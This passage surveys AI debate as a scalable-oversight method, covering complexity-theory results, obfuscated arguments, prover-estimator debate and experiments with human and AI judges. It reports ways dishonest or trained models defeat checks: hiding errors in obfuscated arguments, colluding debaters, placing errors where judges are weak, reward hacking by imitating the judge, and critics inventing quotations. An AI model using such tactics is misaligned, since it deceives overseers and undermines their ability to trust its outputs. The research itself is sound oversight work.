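Suppose the generator states the exact number of primes below 2²⁰⁰. It also states the number in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two add up to the total. If they do but the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is also wrong, and the opponent picks a half with a wrong count. The generator then splits that half in the same way. After 200 rounds, the disputed range contains a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done 200 additions and one primality test, while the fastest direct method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

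The debaters, however, need to know the exact counts, so the result assumes they have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, doubt that even a superhuman AI could solve the hardest cases of NP problems. They think its advantage over people is more likely to come from what it has learned about the world. Whether honest debaters win in practice depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they regard as a question for experiments.

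### How much the judge has to read

The judge in the 2018 result may have to read the whole debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues study how much the judge needs to read. They define the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of bits, from the input and the debate combined, that a judge must read for the honest debater to be able to force the correct verdict. The debate can be any length.

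A computer can carry out any such function as a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one, for instance with AND or OR. If the network has s gates, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits:

1. The generator writes down the output of every gate.
2. The opponent names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs. If the final output contradicts the generator's conclusion, the opponent can name the final gate instead.
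3. The judge reads the name of the gate, which takes log₂(s) bits, and then the gate's output and its two inputs, which take three more.

The judge knows how the gates are connected and what each one does, so these bits are enough to decide whether the gate's output is right. As in the proof for the chain, if the generator's final output is wrong, there must be a first gate with correct inputs and a wrong output, and the opponent can name it. For a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 to identify the gate and three for its inputs and output. For a billion gates, the judge reads 33.

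The same method can shorten the judge's own work. In a PSPACE debate, reading the transcript and reaching a verdict is a computation of polynomial size. The generator can write out that computation too, and the opponent can name one faulty gate in it. The number of bits the judge reads then grows only in proportion to log n, where n is the input length.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove the converse, so the functions a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length advice string that depends only on the input's length. A judge who reads a × log₂ n bits has at most nᵃ positions it could ever read, counting all possible values of those bits. The debaters can therefore leave out the rounds the judge never reads, and the advice can hold a table of everything the judge might do.

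Counting positions also gives a lower limit on how many bits the judge must read. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on the earlier ones, could reach fewer than 2^ℓ different positions. If the answer can depend on any of the n input bits, the judge must be able to reach all n, so ℓ must be at least log₂ n. Deciding whether a million statements are all true therefore takes between 20 and 23 bits.

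About 20 queries is the lower limit for a million-bit input, though the paper's conclusion presents it as the number needed regardless of how complex the problem is. If the judge's computation has n³ gates, the proof guarantees only that 63 bits are enough.

A checker without an opponent needs to choose at random what to check, but random choice gives almost no advantage to a judge with two all-powerful debaters. Even if the judge can choose at random and be wrong up to a third of the time, it must read at least log₂ n − 3 bits for an n-bit input, or about 17 for a million-bit input. The proof uses pairs of inputs that differ in one bit and have opposite answers. For each pair, Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct a single transcript that could arise from either input, so the judge can tell the two apart only by reading the bit that differs. A judge that reads fewer than log₂ n − 3 bits misses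 that bit in at least 7/8 of the pairs. It then gives both inputs the same answer and is wrong about one of them, so its overall error rate is at least 7/16, which is more than the third allowed.

These figures count bits, not human judgements. In the million-gate case, 20 of the 23 bits only give the location to check, like a page and line number. The other three let the judge check one logical operation, which needs no human judgement. In a real argument, the single bit "this paper is sound" could take an expert a week to settle, and the text of one step is much longer than three bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how asking people questions would affect the total. Cross-examination requires checking one claim, whether the argument has 200 claims or a million.

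### Debaters with limited computing power

*Doubly-efficient debate*, the subject of the 2023 paper, counts human judgements directly. It also requires that the honest debater can win with only slightly more computation than carrying out the argument once, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power.

In cross-examination, an honest opponent can find an error in the generator's argument by working through the argument independently and finding the first step where the two versions differ. For an argument of T steps, this takes time proportional to T log T, and the number of questions to the human-judgement oracle stays fixed however large T is. The debaters also need human judgements to work out the steps, but they predict those judgements from what they learned in training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems may predict people less accurately than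 the model assumes.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about this research, gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office in New York but drafted some of its laws. He included a few phrases that gave him great power, and the legislators who passed the laws didn't notice. Under the debate proposal, an equally skilled opponent would look for such phrases, and a person would only have to judge the one it picks out.

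People often disagree about whether a step is right, so the 2023 paper also has a protocol for judgements that vary. Suppose a generator reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and must exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. It excludes one study and predicts that three quarters of human raters would find such a flaw in it. If the opponent disputes the prediction, the checker asks a sample of raters and compares their answers with it.

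The number of answers needed grows with K², where K measures how strongly the conclusion depends on small changes in the judgements. If every probability changes by at most δ, the chance of a "yes" at the end changes by at most Kδ. For the chain example with nearly certain steps, K is about 200. Raising each step's chance of failure by 0.1 percentage points raises the chance that the chain fails by about 18 percentage points.

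With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million answers about the disputed step. Better constants would presumably reduce this greatly, but just distinguishing a probability of 0.75 from one of 0.65 with 95% reliability takes about 250 answers. One run also guarantees only that the checker accepts a true conclusion with probability at least 0.6 and a false one with probability at most 0.4. A single check is therefore enough only when people's judgements of the step are dependable.

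Both protocols also require the generator to write out the full argument in steps a person could judge, even though the checker reads only one. But an AI system may reach its answer through shortcuts it learned from a huge training set. If it takes 10,000 large steps, and each needs 10,000 human-sized steps to justify, the full argument has 100 million steps. The debaters could write out only the 10,000 large steps and expand the one in dispute, but then the opponent has to know which large step is wrong.

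### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee assumes that the opponent can find the error, gains from exposing it and doesn't collude with the generator. It also assumes that the checker judges the chosen step correctly. If the opponent doesn't meet its conditions, the checker can do worse than with a lottery. The table shows the chance of catching the single false claim in the chain example if the opponent chooses all ten claims to check.

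| Opponent | Chance of catching the false claim |
|---|---|
| Knows which claim is false | 100% |
| Has narrowed it down to 40 claims | 25% |
| Guesses at random | 5% |
| Colludes with the generator and names only true claims | 0% |

The checker's mistakes also do more damage when a debater chooses the step. Suppose the checker would wrongly reject four of the 200 steps in a true argument, perhaps because they are counterintuitive. Ten random checks would include at least one of the four about 19% of the time, but an opponent that can predict these mistakes can name one every time. A generator arguing for a false conclusion can exploit the opposite mistake by putting its error in a kind of step that the checker always accepts, so that the opponent gains nothing by naming it.

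Asking more people helps if their mistakes are random. The post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* points out that a procedure can overcome noise in human answers by sampling enough of them, but that it must also withstand systematic errors. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that human evaluators' biases can produce such errors. Irving and colleagues worry about *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by what one already believes instead of by its logic. They suggest a majority vote among several judges, which works only if most of the judges are free of the bias.

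Wrong verdicts also harm training, because the debaters learn from them what wins. Lechner and colleagues study debaters that don't know the judge's standards in advance and get one verdict per question. They prove that on some problems the best learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, but on the order of d × k mistakes if k of the verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answers and all but k of them are correct, the number of mistakes can stay close to k when k is large.

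The opponent must gain exactly what the generator loses, and vice versa. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but the two could then collude on lies that are consistent with each other, because the judge has no independent definition of honesty. Opposite rewards remove the motive to collude, unless a debater can tamper with the software so that both win.

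Even with the right rewards, training may not produce a good opponent. Once both debaters are honest, the opponent gets no practice at exposing lies and may lose the ability. A generator that starts lying again will then win for a while. Irving and colleagues suggest training against a pool of earlier opponents, which sometimes prevents such cycles. Lechner and colleagues found problems on which opposing debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can't simply replace opposing ones, though, because a checker who faces a strategic generator needs an opponent with an incentive to expose it.

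The opponent must also be about as capable as the generator. The simplest way to ensure this is to use the same model for both, but a copy is likely to have the same blind spots. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that shared weights, data and training may make the outputs of AI systems more correlated than those of people. Shared blind spots matter especially after training, when the 2023 proposal no longer uses human judges and relies on the generator's answer unless the opponent objects. A different model might not share them, but it could be too weak to find errors that the generator hides on purpose.

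Even an equally capable opponent may be able to tell that a conclusion is false but not where the error is. If the generator has produced an obfuscated argument, one whose few errors are too hard to find, the opponent may have to guess which claim to check. In the chain example, ten guesses would include the false claim only 5% of the time.

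## What happens when the opposing debater cannot find the error?

In a project that began at OpenAI in 2019, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with people instead of AI systems. They found that honest debaters often couldn't locate an error they knew was there.

### Physics questions and lay judges

In each debate, one person honestly defended the right answer, another defended a wrong one, and a judge who knew less physics tried to pick the right one. The debaters were mostly researchers on the project and contractors. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take careful thought but little mathematics. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader has to decide whether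 the water level falls, stays the same or rises.

Early on, even smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and changed what their words meant when challenged, so the researchers introduced stricter rules and cross-examination. They also began to screen judges, accepting only those who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. These judges were attentive but still found the physics hard.

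Barnes played both sides in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. On the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that the distances would differ. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't say which step was at fault.

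*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, calls this the problem of obfuscated arguments. As far as they could tell, every physics question they were studying allowed a false argument of this kind. They drew the arguments as trees, in which each claim is supported by the claims below it. At the early forks of a false argument's tree, nobody could tell which half contained the mistake, and the only apparent way to find it was to read every claim.

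The honest arguments were long too. Two of the honest trees already had about 30 claims each, with less than half of the tree written out. The debaters also differed little on any single claim. The largest disagreement at the bottom of these trees was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. Small differences compound, because 30 independent claims that are each 96% likely have only a 29% chance of all being true. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably too much to ask.

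### Two arguments that look alike

The judge sees a long argument, a debater who calls it sound, and an opponent who insists that it contains an error but can't say where. This looks the same whether the argument is false or the opponent is bluffing about a true one. Checking a few steps hardly helps, because almost all the steps of a false argument are correct too. If the judge ignores objections that don't name a step, the judge will accept false arguments. But if such objections count, an opponent can defeat any long, fragile argument without doing any work.

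Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so an honest debater can present such a test along with a proof that it works. A dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors because there are none below some value X and none above it. One of these two claims must be false, but neither debater knows which. An opponent who could always tell could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range, and nobody knows an efficient way to factor such numbers. The dishonest debater can also say that one of the steps in the honest proof is wrong but it is hard to say which.

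An honest debater might help the judge tell these arguments apart by arguing that experts would have noticed a mistake in the primality proof, whereas nobody would expect to stumble on a factor of RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano found no similar way to tell the physics arguments apart. A physicist may feel that one way of setting up a problem is cleaner than another, but that feeling comes from having solved many problems and is hard to turn into claims a layperson can check.

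### When pointing becomes guessing

An opponent who can't locate the error has to guess which branch to follow. Suppose each claim splits into q subclaims, only one of them false, and the splitting goes d levels deep. Random guesses then reach the error with probability 1/q^d, the same as picking one of the bottom claims at random. For RSA-2048, the smaller factor lies below the number's square root, which has 1,024 binary digits. Finding it by halving the range would take about 1,024 correct guesses in a row.

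Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate is reliable only for arguments in which a random search would find a flaw. Such an argument is either small or can't be false without containing many flaws, which is the property sensitivity measures. They add that anyone with the resources to search a small argument this way hardly needs a debate, because both debaters could write out their arguments in full and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read every step. Debate between efficient debaters then covers only the complexity class MA instead of PSPACE. MA contains the problems for which a judge who can toss coins can check a single written proof of manageable length.

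That is a serious loss, because experts often know things without having a short argument for them. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in an answer far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument that lets a layperson verify it with the same confidence.

### Stating doubt instead of naming a claim

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a change to a program that puts all the logic into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer can't say where they are, and its author probably can't either. A reviewer could still reasonably put a low probability on the claim that the code works. Prover-estimator debate asks the opponent only for such probabilities. The generator acts as the *prover* and the opponent as the *estimator*:

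1. The prover states a conclusion, and the estimator gives a probability that it is true.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. A program draws "true" or "false" for each subclaim with these probabilities and applies the aggregator. On average, the result is the probability that the estimator's new figures imply for the claim. The prover gains if this differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
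5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim and its probability.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim. If its probability was p and the prover called that too low, the prover gains 1 − p if the claim is true and loses p if it is false. If the prover called it too high, the signs are reversed.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes rise each round, so the final human verdict counts most. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if its conclusion matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability.

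Suppose the prover defends a false conclusion in the chain example and neither side knows which of the 200 claims is false. The estimator gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and each claim 99.5%, because exactly one claim is false. These figures are consistent with each other, so the prover gains nothing in step 4. It then picks a claim and says that 99.5% is too low. The person finds the claim true in 199 cases out of 200, and the prover gains 0.005 each time. In the remaining case the prover loses 0.995, so its gain averages zero.

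If all 200 claims are true and a dishonest estimator gives the same figures, the prover gains 0.005 every time. The prover therefore does slightly better by being honest than by lying, although neither side could have located an error.

The prover now chooses which claim to check, because the opponent can't choose well without finding the error. The prover gains from choosing only if it has information that the estimator's probabilities don't reflect. An error that neither side can find used to help the generator, but no longer does.

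Letting a generator choose which claim to check is normally dangerous, and it is dangerous here too if the prover knows more than the estimator. A strategic generator that put its error at claim 58 would always pick another claim, call 99.5% too low and gain 0.005, just like an honest prover. The estimator therefore has to know about claim 58 too. In the discussion below the post, Irving says that the two debaters should be similar models and that the estimator should have access to the prover's thoughts or context. If the prover is a much stronger or very different model, he expects it to find arguments that the estimator can't defend against. The proof meets this condition by letting the estimator consult the prover's strategy throughout its computation.

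### What the guarantee promises

Soundness and completeness now describe average rewards instead of the chance of accepting a conclusion. With d levels of splitting, sensitivity ρ at each level, and a prover that answers a share c of the questions correctly, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove:

- Completeness: a prover that knows the answers to all its subclaims, and whose arguments have a sensitivity of at most ρ, earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
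- Soundness: for every prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward to at most c/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η is a small error.

A prover that answers 90% of questions correctly can earn at most about 90% of the reward it would earn by always being right, so training that increases its reward should push it towards correct answers. Soundness holds even if the prover's arguments are fragile or obfuscated.

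The estimator's computation grows with 1/η², and η has to be small compared with the honest reward. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in one step, because the estimator in the proof assigns a probability to every combination of answers. For 99 papers there are about 6 × 10²⁹ combinations, so the theorem is useful only when each claim splits into a few subclaims. A real model might produce good probabilities without listing every combination, but the theorem wouldn't cover that case.

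The proof also doesn't provide a way to find the estimator in practice. It builds the estimator by starting from uniform probabilities and repeatedly correcting them wherever the prover could tell them from the truth. The estimator is small because few corrections are needed. But each correction uses the right answers, which nobody has, so training has to find a similar estimator by other means.

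### Stability and its correction

An honest prover earns its reward when the estimator understates the probability of a true claim. In the chain example, a dishonest estimator can deny a true conclusion by understating each claim's probability by only half a percentage point. In the redundant example, with all 67 asserted claims true, the estimator must treat either A or at least 17 of the 66 papers as false to deny the conclusion. However it divides its doubt, it understates the probability of at least one claim by at least 1/4.88, or about 20.5 percentage points, and the prover can pick that claim.

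The protocol's *stability* condition requires that if the estimator's probability for every subclaim is within ε of the truth, the probability it implies for the main claim must be within ρε of the truth. The argument's sensitivity is the smallest ρ for which this holds.

The 2025 version of the paper defined stability using the conditional probability of each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the definition in July 2026 to use each subclaim's overall probability.

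In the prime-factor example, exactly one of the two claims, "no factor below X" and "no factor above X", is false, and an estimator that cannot determine which can reasonably give each 50%. In the 2025 protocol, a program drew an answer for the first claim, and the prover could then continue with the estimator's conditional probability for the second, which would be 0 or 1 because the first answer determines the second. If it was 0, the prover could call it too low, and if it was 1, too high. Either way the prover would win half the time and lose nothing otherwise, so a dishonest prover could gain from the estimator's uncertainty. If the protocol instead uses the overall probability of 50%, the prover loses as often as it wins.

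The correction also changed how the condition treats fragile arguments. The main theorem of the 2025 version required the error in a claim's probability to be less than half of the largest error allowed in the subclaims. Barnes objected in the discussion of the post that this excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. Under the corrected definition, a fragile argument has a large ρ and gives an honest prover a smaller reward. If the prover repeatedly splits the chain example in half, it reaches single claims after eight levels. Each level has ρ = 2, so the guaranteed reward is 1/2⁹, or about 0.002.

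In practice this may not be enough to train on. A protocol with a fixed limit on ρ also still rejects true conclusions whose only supporting arguments are fragile, such as long proofs or narrow majorities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical claims and prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on less exact evidence. If the prover stabilizes an argument by taking a vote over many pieces of evidence, someone also has to establish that the pieces are independent, since the protocol doesn't check this.

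Barnes doesn't think the protocol solves her original physics examples. She had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness, since a judge who rejects every argument that might be obfuscated is safe but also rejects many true ones. She finds it plausible, though, that the honest debaters in her experiments used the wrong tactics and could have found more stable arguments by relying on independent lines of evidence. Nobody has tested this systematically. Jacob Pfau, another participant in the discussion, proposes asking debaters whether a textbook uses a particular theorem to prove another, without letting the judge see the proof. The debaters would have to argue from their sense of what makes a proof natural, and Pfau isn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

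### Training and single decisions

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's probabilities are reliable only on average over many questions. That can be enough for training, where a model goes through many debates and no single mistake matters much. Developers can also check whether training has worked by looking at the prover's average reward. If it stays below what an honest prover could earn, either the model is giving wrong answers or it has no stable arguments for the right ones.

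The theorem doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will reach this point. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, first tried to train language models with the protocol. The prover defended answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages, and larger models replaced the human judge. The main experiment used a one-billion-parameter model as both prover and estimator. It updated the estimator five times as often as the prover, since in theory the estimator should adapt to whatever the prover does. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% without a clear upward trend. The prover's reward was mostly negative, and the prover hardly changed from its starting point. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better.

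Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way language models learn, but their results can't distinguish this from simpler causes. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave almost everything a probability near 50%. The debates were also too shallow to test obfuscation. Guan and Hou say the results don't refute the theory, but the results do show that a developer can't rely on the right incentives alone to produce a competent prover and estimator.

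Even with a well-trained pair of debaters, the checker would have difficulty relying on one debate for a single important decision. In the chain example, 199 out of 200 debates about a false conclusion end exactly like a debate about a true one, with a person confirming one claim and the prover gaining 0.005. The difference shows up in the average over hundreds of debates. Repeating the debate on the same argument is not a reliable remedy, because the estimator may be overconfident about this argument and compensate for that on others. Buhl and colleagues therefore rely on debate only in low-stakes settings, where training continues while the system is in use.

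Li and colleagues later removed the dependence on averages. Each run of their protocol has a known minimum chance of exposing a false conclusion, whatever the generator does, so a checker can repeat the protocol on one argument until the remaining risk is acceptable. In the chain example, however, this takes as many runs as random checking would take draws, if claims can be drawn more than once.

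## What have experiments with limited checks found?

In a small experiment from 2026, a few extra checks made AI judges worse. In principle, an extra check can't make a careful judge worse, because the judge can ignore the result.

### When checking a few facts led to more errors

The experimenter used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents and produced 106 questions about them. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a trading bloc relative to its rival. Each question came with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, read the description and argued for opposite answers in three statements each. A judge model that hadn't read the description then picked the winner. Because the continents were fictional, the judge couldn't know the answers from its training.

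Before deciding, the judge could send a limited number of queries to another copy of the 70B model, which had the description. Each query had to ask whether the description supported one assertion from the debate, and the answer could be "yes", "no" or "not addressed". Each setting covered 318 debates, three per question, except the 20-query setting, which covered 39.

| Queries allowed | Wrong verdicts, 70B judge | Wrong verdicts, 8B judge |
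|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | not tested |

The larger judge sided with the dishonest debater in 30 debates when it had two queries, and in 6 when it had none. The experimenter read the debates that a judge got right without queries but wrong with them, and found two causes of these errors.

Misleading answers caused about 60% of these errors for the larger judge. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text reported the payment and didn't mention a dispute, but the answering model replied "no", which made a true claim by the honest debater look false.

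About 80% of the smaller judge's errors came from checking claims that were true but irrelevant. The judge picked a true statement from the dishonest debater that had little to do with the question. When the check confirmed the statement, the judge concluded that this debater had the better case.

Both mistakes are possible because these debates had no agreed rule for combining claims, so the judge had to decide how much each answer mattered. In the redundant example, a checker who confirms one of the 66 papers knows this proves little, because 49 could be sound even if the conclusion is false. Without such a rule, a judge can easily give one confirmed fact too much weight.

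The design probably exaggerates the harm. The larger judge was almost always right without any queries, so checks could do little to improve its accuracy. The dishonest debater may also have been too weak to build a convincing false case. A more reliable answering model would have prevented many of the larger judge's errors. The perfect result with 20 queries is also weak evidence, because a sample of 39 independent debates would contain no errors about 12% of the time even if the true error rate were still 5.3%.

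The judge chose which claims to check, and the experiment didn't compare those choices with random selection. The dishonest debater was told to defend the wrong answer but wasn't trained to avoid checks. The result therefore suggests that judges may use checks poorly, but it doesn't show how well they would catch a strategic generator.

### What one objection adds

Many debate experiments in 2023 and 2024 asked judges questions about a story that only the debaters could read. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that debate helped judges, and that human judges did better than AI judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training debaters against copies of themselves made judges more accurate. Some of the benefit in these experiments probably came from the debaters' quotations, which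 showed judges parts of the story.

A checker with a long argument has the whole text but not enough time to verify all of it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied a situation closer to this, in which the judge sees both the problem and the proposed answer. On 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, a strong model proposed an answer and argued for it. A critic running on the same model said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

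Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly. The critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. In those three pairs, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more correct ones.

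The whole gain came from the critic's opening message. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who read only the opening messages gave the same verdict as judges who read the full debate. A good opening gave the judge something specific to test, such as an input on which the program fails or a puzzle grid that breaks the proposed rule. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second independent defender of the proposer's side didn't produce the same gain. This fits the theory of cross-examination, in which the opponent helps mainly by naming the step to check.

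In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked less. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts for signs that the judge had worked through the problem on its own. For one pair, they found such signs in 67% to 82% of verdicts without a critic, but in 16% to 31% with one. The judge summarised the critic's objection instead of testing it. Because the study had only five pairs and the two problems occurred together, it can't separate their effects.

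Adding roles can also make verdicts worse. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared a single model acting as judge with a "tribunal" of several roles, all played by that same model. Both judged 300 claims using fixed evidence. The single judge was right on 186 and the tribunal on 164.

In the study by Elasky and colleagues, the critic could agree with the proposer. The proposer defended its own best answer and wasn't told to deceive, so the gains apply to honest mistakes. The study also didn't compare the critic's objection with a random check, such as running the program on a randomly chosen input.

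### People as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between two statements about a topic, said how confident they were, read a debate and then chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for their assigned statements in three turns of at most 100 words each.

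Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. In the consultancy condition, participants questioned a single AI system that argued for one statement, which could be true or false. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The improvement is statistically significant, but it is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing and ended only a little above it. The two groups finished nine points apart, which could be due to chance with roughly 100 people in each condition.

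Combining judgements helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped the participants' answers and weighted each one by the person's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not raise accuracy further.

The results for AI judges varied widely. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the AI judges already knew many of the facts, so debate gave them little new information. The paper's title overstates the contrast between people and weaker models, since the two groups began with different knowledge and some models improved.

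Nobody in this study could look anything up. The debaters chose which points to raise, and the judges had only the transcript and what they already knew, so the budget was zero checks. The study had no condition with randomly chosen points, and the debaters had no training for the task. The study suggests that opposing arguments can correct some false beliefs, but a checker who is still wrong about 42% of the time needs a way to verify claims.

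### Challenging the most suspicious claim

The checker can also choose what to question as the conversation goes on. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tested this with a method they call prover-verifier deliberation. A prover model answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five subclaims. A second model, the verifier, accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the subclaim that looks most suspicious. If challenged, the prover must defend the subclaim or change its answer, and the exchange can last up to 12 turns. Sedoc and colleagues treat an answer as reliable if the verifier accepts it and the prover has never changed it.

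On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the method worked well for some pairs of models. With GPT-5.4 as prover and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini as verifier, only 43% of the answers counted as reliable, but 97.6% of those were correct, compared with 62.8% of the others.

Sedoc and colleagues also used 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection of expert-level questions. With GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, 59% of the reliable answers were correct, compared with 31% of the rest. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier, 15% of the reliable answers were correct, compared with 22% of the rest. The second difference is small enough to be due to chance, but Haiku's acceptance was at least no sign that an answer was correct. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted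 those it couldn't assess.

For soundness, what matters is how many false answers get through. Zhang and colleagues later calculated this from the public records of the experiment:

| Prover and verifier | Questions | False answers accepted unchanged | True answers accepted unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 4% (2 of 45) | 54% |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 15% (7 of 47) | 67% |
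| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 37% (110 of 298) | 73% |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 32% (134 of 417) | 25% |

In these runs, the prover gave the answer it judged best. Zhang and colleagues then tested a dishonest prover. They gave Sonnet 4.6 the correct answer to each GPQA question, told it to defend a wrong one, and didn't warn Haiku, the verifier. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of 198 runs. It did so in 9.1% when they also told the prover to keep up a convincing defence and that the verifier was a smaller model, though the difference could be due to chance.

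Haiku accepted 9.1% of deliberate lies, compared with 15% of the honest mistakes in the table. This is probably because honest mistakes happen mostly on hard questions, where Haiku is weak too, while the dishonest prover had to lie about every question, including the easy ones. A strategic generator would lie only where the verifier is weak, so the acceptance rate for its lies could be higher than 9.1%. The verifier didn't follow Zhang and colleagues' formal rule for accumulating evidence, so their soundness guarantee doesn't apply to these runs.

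The experiments don't show how much the verifier's choice of subclaim matters. Sedoc and colleagues didn't compare the verifier's choices with random ones, and 12 turns were enough for the verifier to challenge all three to five subclaims. Choosing among 200 subclaims would be far harder.

They compared the method with asking Sonnet each question eight times and trusting only unanimous answers. Those answers were correct 91.5% of the time and covered 72% of the questions. The challenge method reached 84.2% accuracy on 77% of the questions, or 89.9% on 65% if the verifier had to make at least one challenge. For the same pair of models, Zhang and colleagues report 93.5% accuracy on about 55%, so it isn't clear which method is better. But the two methods make different errors. In one comparison, the verifier accepted 13 wrong answers, and repeated questioning produced no unanimous answer for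 nine of those questions.

### Generators that learn what the judge accepts

A model can be prompted to lie, but training can also teach it which lies work. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker AI judge accepted its solution. They never updated the judge, and they used the correct answers only for measurement.

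Without a critic, the judge accepted more and more solutions while the model's accuracy fell. The model learned to add comments that imitated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to act as a critic too, rewarding it when the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and stayed near that peak. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

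The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it soon won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to such exploitation unless developers restrict the debaters. They also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

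Letting the generator reply made the weakened judge's verdicts more accurate. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from later speeches, but their critics had not been trained in a way that rewarded false objections. A reply is probably more useful when the critic may raise false objections. A checker who relies on an opponent's first objection should therefore be able to verify it, not just read it.

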